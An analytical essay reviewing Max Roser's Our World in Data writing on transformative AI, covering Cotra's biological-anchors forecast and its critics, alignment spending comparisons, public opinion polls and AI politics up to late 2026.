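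Alexander goes too far in saying that the 2050s "no longer seems plausible" as a central date. Transformative AI has not arrived, and the experts on the LEAP panel still give a median of 2050 for AGI, if it comes this century. So far, an input to the model has proved wrong, but not its date. Alexander is also pleased that the corrected model's date of 2030 "matches the current vibes", but this only shows that it agrees with other forecasts, some by people Cotra's study influenced.

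### The critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the method as soon as he had read it and expected AI to come sooner. He thought the brain's computation was no guide to what a machine would need, and he expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. In Alexander's 2022 paraphrase, Yudkowsky says that two years before the end of the world somebody will publish another biological estimate putting AGI 30 years away. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* notes that Yudkowsky gave few numbers, though he had offered an even bet on 2030, "not totally seriously".

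Earlier estimates of this kind have a mixed record. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 changed the date to 2040. But around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same kind of reasoning to predict the late 2020s, which is closer than Cotra's date to what many AI developers now expect.

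Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect shorter timelines but mostly wrong about the reason, because existing methods kept improving along fairly smooth trends. He counts one relevant break, in about 2024, when developers began letting models reason at length before answering. He does not think it was big enough to be a new paradigm.

A user of the forum LessWrong disagrees, arguing that this was just the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind, since it produced large gains without the usual increase in training. GPT-5 probably used less than about ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Another user answered that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace bigger training runs for long.

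The LessWrong author objects more strongly to the anchors themselves. Cotra calculated the evolution figure by assuming that the average ancestor had about as much brainpower as a nematode, a tiny worm. She multiplied 10²¹ such animals by 10⁴ operations per second and by 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution, which gives 10⁴¹ operations. The author sees no reason why the computation in worms should indicate how hard it is to build AI, and argues that averaging several estimates helps only if the process behind them makes sense.

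Alexander argues in the forecast's defence that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that the result barely changes if only the medium-horizon anchor remains. That is a good reason not to worry about the evolution anchor's assumptions about worms. Ahuja and Schmidt's alternative calculation, based on the energy that reaches the Earth, lowers the evolution figure only to 2 × 10⁴⁰. But if the other anchors make so little difference, the forecast depends on guesses about the network's size and the horizon, and nobody has yet been able to check either.

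Under Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis, a brain-sized network could become transformative after training on short examples. By the rough conversion above, nobody has yet trained a model with that much effective compute. Alexander claims that a horizon of seconds can already be ruled out, because AI systems can do most tasks that take people a few seconds and have not transformed the world. This confuses the length of the tasks a model can do with the length of the examples it learns from.

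The blogger Nostalgebraist objected on different grounds, arguing that the elaborate model was essentially an extrapolation of Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing, because if prices keep falling for long enough, any amount of computation becomes affordable. He added, almost in passing, that the forecast for algorithms depended on a single paper about image classifiers. Alexander thinks that the main objection has mattered little, since AGI now seems likely to come before Moore's law fails, but that Nostalgebraist identified the model's worst error in the aside.

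Nostalgebraist's broader point, that a few weak guesses determine the result, has held up better than Alexander's verdict on Moore's law suggests. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that Cotra's model gave only a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 when forecasters with strong track records supplied the figures for hardware prices, spending and algorithms. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* attributes much of the gap between this result and Cotra's to different estimates of how fast the price of computation would fall. It concludes that the forecasters' near-term figures were so far off that they deserved little weight.

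Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* changed the inputs in the other direction and found that 2025 to 2040 was the most likely period. He expected faster algorithmic progress and objected that Cotra had used single values for inputs she should have treated as uncertain. The model would have given more weight to early dates if she had used a range for algorithmic progress.

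### Cotra's forecasts in 2026

Cotra now works at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, and she bases her recent forecasts on those tests rather than on the brain. METR reports a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. In January 2026 the best model had a time horizon of about five hours on software tasks, and Cotra predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She also gave a 10% chance that AI could take over nearly all AI research and development at the leading company by then.

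Within two months Cotra withdrew her 24-hour forecast as too low. A model released in February had scored about 12 hours, though with a margin of error from five to 66 hours. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), she raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours. People can usually divide a project that long into smaller pieces, and she thought teams of AI agents might do the same, which would make the length of a task matter less and less.

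Looking back at her predictions for 2025, Cotra found that she had expected too much progress on most benchmarks and far too little revenue for AI companies. In an August 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, she scored ten of her January predictions and judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her expectations, with several systems earning perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but no AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests.

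Cotra did not think this meant she should automatically raise her odds of more extreme outcomes. She had picked the milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and easily specified tasks also tend to be easier for AI.

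## The call for public attention and how it was received

Roser closes the essay by calling for more people to inform themselves about AI and get involved. Otherwise, he writes, "a few entrepreneurs and engineers" will continue to determine how it changes everybody's lives. He grants that these few understand how powerful the technology is becoming, but complains that everyone else has left the decision to them.

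Roser asks for public funding, public attention and public engagement. His request for funding is the clearest. He says that little public money goes to AI safety research and that this should change. He wants people to give AI their attention by learning about the technology and what is at stake. He says least about engagement. He proposes no law, regulator or treaty, and he doesn't explain how a well-informed citizen would influence what a company trains. His most specific advice is for individuals to consider working on AI safety, because one more person can make a real difference in such a small field.

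Roser also fails to distinguish between two reasons for involving the public. One is that it seems unfair for a few people to decide something that affects everyone, which would be true even if the public chose badly. The other, he suggests, is that wider involvement would make AI safer, but that depends on what an engaged public would ask for. People might press for caution or for cheaper and more capable products, and the essay offers no evidence about which is more likely.

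### The spending comparison

To support the charge of neglect, Roser cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that between $10 million and $50 million was spent on the alignment problem in 2020. Corporate investment in AI that year was $153 billion, which Roser describes as "more than 2000-times larger".

That multiple fits an earlier version of the essay better. An undated copy on an Our World in Data test site gives corporate investment as $125 billion. The copy contains a grammatical error that no longer appears on the live page, so it almost certainly predates the corrections Roser made in October 2024. His note about those corrections mentions only grammar and layout. At some point he changed the dollar figure but not the multiple.

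| Corporate investment in 2020 | Ratio to $50 million | Ratio to $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| $125 billion (older text) | 2,500 | 12,500 |
| $153 billion (current text) | 3,060 | 15,300 |

The new figure probably comes from revised data. Our World in Data takes its investment series from the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The 2023 edition put corporate investment in 2021 at $276.1 billion, as Quartz reported. A year later, the Index gave $337 billion for 2021, according to Gizmodo. Both this increase and the one from $125 billion to $153 billion are 22%.

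Roser explains in an endnote that Ord projected his spending figure, in his book *The Precipice*, from a 2017 estimate by a researcher named Farquhar, so it depends on an assumption about how spending grew over the next three years. The figure also covers only alignment. Roser says that work on all the other social harms of AI is short of resources too, but he gives no figure for that.

The corporate figure is a total of deals. An older Our World in Data description of the series lists mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes, private investment and public offerings. The current description, in *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026), adds that the series leaves out publicly traded companies and companies' internal spending on research or infrastructure. So Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI in early 2023 would count, but Google's spending on its own AI research would not. Acquisitions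 count, although the money goes to the previous owners and need not pay for any new research. By November 2026 the site had given the chart a more accurate title, *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (Mathieu, Giattino and colleagues, 2023). The essay still calls the same kind of figure "corporate AI investment".

Our World in Data also adjusts the series for inflation, using American consumer prices. Roser explains in *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources dedicated to its development* that no price index exists for the things AI companies buy, so the adjusted figures show what else the money could have bought. That suits an argument about a society's priorities, but it would be a poor guide to how much AI research the money paid for.

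Corporate investment in AI has since grown to $581.69 billion in 2025, more than double the year before, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). That total includes $344.66 billion in private investment and $214.44 billion in mergers and acquisitions. If alignment spending had kept pace with corporate investment since 2020, it would have been between $38 million and $190 million in 2025, ignoring inflation.

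In early 2023, Benjamin Hilton, whose article on preventing an AI catastrophe Roser recommends, raised his estimate of the number of people working directly on AI existential risk from 300 to 400 full-time equivalents. Van der Merwe and Stafforini noted the change in the seventh issue of their newsletter, *Future Matters*. The increase may reflect better counting as well as growth.

Spending on AI safety would be harder to measure now than in 2020, because so much of the relevant work takes place inside AI companies. Training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and easier to sell, so the cost could be classified as either safety or product development, and companies have a reason to call it safety. The same issue of *Future Matters* describes a warning by Lizka Vaintrob about "safety-washing", in which AI companies present themselves as more careful than they are, much as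 polluters advertise their green credentials.

A narrower comparison, using spending on computing, avoids some of the problems with deals. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on computing in 2025 and Anthropic $6.8 billion. Some of that paid for serving customers, but all of it went to building or running AI. If alignment work had received $1 billion that year, at least 20 times Ord's figure for 2020, corporate investment would still have been about 580 times as large, and the two companies' combined computing bills 23 times as large. Roser's point about the imbalance holds for almost any reasonable choice of figures, but the multiple of 2,000 depends too much on that choice to be quoted as a measurement.

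A large funding imbalance doesn't by itself show that safety research needs more money. Chips and data centres are expensive, and a research field can cost much less without being underfunded. Roser's own history of the technology suggests as much, since he stresses that AI advanced for decades on modest budgets. To show that safety work gets too little, he would need to say what more money would buy. Linda Linsefors and Amber Dawn propose a more useful test in a post described in the *EA and LW forum weekly summary* (2023). They argue that people should ask whether a particular solution is neglected, since a problem can attract plenty of resources while some of the best ways of tackling it attract few.

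### Reprints and responses

Our World in Data (2022) featured the essay in its 26 December newsletter, reusing the opening passage about entrepreneurs and engineers. Elsewhere, the companion articles got more exposure, with reprints by the World Economic Forum and Singularity Hub, a technology news site. Roser restated his case in a social media thread in April 2023.

The World Economic Forum put a short list of points above each reprint, and these lists are less accurate than the articles. In the list above *How has AI developed over the years and what's next?* (2022), the Forum wrote that Roser predicts a transformative system will "likely" exist by 2040. In the article, Roser was reporting a forecast by Cotra, who gave this a 50% probability. The Forum also called Claude Shannon's robotic mouse of 1950 the first AI system, but Roser had written only that it was the first system he mentions.

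Above its reprint of the timelines article, *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years*, the Forum wrote that 90% of experts find it plausible that AI will transform the world within 100 years. In the 2022 survey behind that figure, 90% of respondents gave a date within a century for an even chance of human-level AI. The Forum replaced human-level AI with a transformation of the world, which the survey had not asked about. It also understated the result, because an even chance is more than plausible, and the other 10%, who gave later dates or none, might also have called it plausible. These errors are small, but they appear in the list at the top, which is all that many readers take away.

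Members of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, responded warmly but briefly. On 7 February 2023, Will Aldred posted a link to Our World in Data's timelines article, along with its closing passage on how little attention institutions were paying. The post received 101 points from readers' votes. A copy of the page shows one comment, in which Vasco Grilo called Our World in Data's AI articles and graphs "great" and pointed to a literature review of AI forecasts by the research group Epoch. Many of these readers already took the subject seriously, so their approval is weak evidence that Roser reached the wider public he was writing for.

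Hardly any published criticism addresses the essay directly. The most relevant challenge came from Holden Karnofsky, who is on Roser's side and whose definition of transformative AI Roser uses. In early 2023 Karnofsky wrote about how to spread concern about the technology. According to van der Merwe and Stafforini, he favoured helping people understand how the dangers arise and stressing that they threaten everyone. He wanted less emphasis on how important powerful AI is, how soon it might come, and dangers that the writer doesn't explain.

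Roser explains step by step how people could lose control of an AI system, which is the kind of message Karnofsky wanted. But he also builds the essay around the scale of the coming change. A government that hears mainly that AI will be as important as the industrial revolution may decide to build it before its rivals do. Roser treats public attention as good in itself and does not consider that it could speed up the race.

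AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based organisation that studies automated decision-making, objected in 2025 to the focus on artificial general intelligence. It was criticising a position that Roser shares with many others, not replying to him. His essay partly addresses the worry that talk of future machines distracts from people whom existing systems already harm. Roser starts his account of the risks with present harms, including the Dutch benefits scandal, and says that work on the whole range of social harms needs more resources. But he explains the alignment problem at much greater length than any present harm, and alignment is the only safety work for which he gives a budget.

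Like Roser, Bregman complains in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* that people refuse to take the prospect of transformative AI seriously, but he gives a different reason. Roser blamed films and a failure of imagination, while Bregman's explanation is more social, that people his readers respect had agreed there was nothing to worry about. He compares liberals, journalists and academics who dismiss the threat from AI with conservatives who denied climate change. One of his examples is a March 2023 New York Times article in which Noam Chomsky called ChatGPT a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching".

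Roser defines transformative AI only by its effects. A reader who agrees with Chomsky that chatbots do not reason could therefore still expect them to change the world, and could accept the rest of the essay's argument.

### Public attention since 2022

Roser wrote in the timelines article that public debate and "decision-making at major institutions" had not caught up with the prospect of transformative AI, which was often not mentioned, "not even in a footnote". In the essay, he wrote that the alignment problem was getting little attention from the wider public.

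This view was already a little too pessimistic about public opinion. In a Monmouth University poll that the *EA and LW forum weekly summary* reported in February 2023, 55% of Americans thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, up from 44% in 2015. The same share favoured a federal agency to regulate AI, and 60% had heard of products such as ChatGPT. The poll does not show that people were paying attention, since they can agree with a pollster that something is dangerous and then not think about it for months. Around the same time, the Oxford researchers Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen gave evidence on the risks of AI to a British parliamentary committee.

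Public concern about AI then rose, but in 2025 it was still lower than forecasters had predicted. By the autumn of 2026 it was widespread. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, headlined its October results *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The Monmouth poll asked different questions, so the two polls can't be compared to measure how far opinion moved.

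The American midterm elections in November were a better test of whether the subject had entered politics. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. However, the publication Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), judged that AI seemed to decide few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly.

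The candidates' themes were jobs, bills and children, which affect voters directly and concern them whether or not they believe AI will bring a transformation on the scale of farming. Roser hoped that people would engage once they grasped how large the change could be, but many seem to have engaged because of its smaller and more immediate effects.

Some politicians have gone much further than Roser. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). The bill has not become law. Roser had thought a worldwide halt would be very hard to achieve.

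Heads of government now talk about losing control of AI in terms close to Roser's. In a 30 November statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always stay in control. But he indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Roser's complaint that institutions ignore the subject is out of date, though his complaint about who holds the power is much less dated.

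### Who decides in 2026

Our World in Data's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence*, still stated in November 2026 that the development and use of AI were "left to a small group of entrepreneurs and engineers". This is weak evidence about 2026 because the sentence may be old. The page's suggested citation is dated 2023, and the newest article listed on it is from January 2025.

On 30 November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. People who share Roser's worries may welcome these cautious decisions, but Anthropic made them on its own and could reverse them on its own.

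One of the essay's two hopes could therefore be met without the other. A company can become more careful without giving outsiders a larger say, and Roser's fairness objection would still stand. How much outsiders could see would also matter. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. In 2022, members of the public could see how far AI had come by trying most of what Roser described. If the companies keep their strongest systems to themselves, people will have to rely on what the companies choose to tell them.
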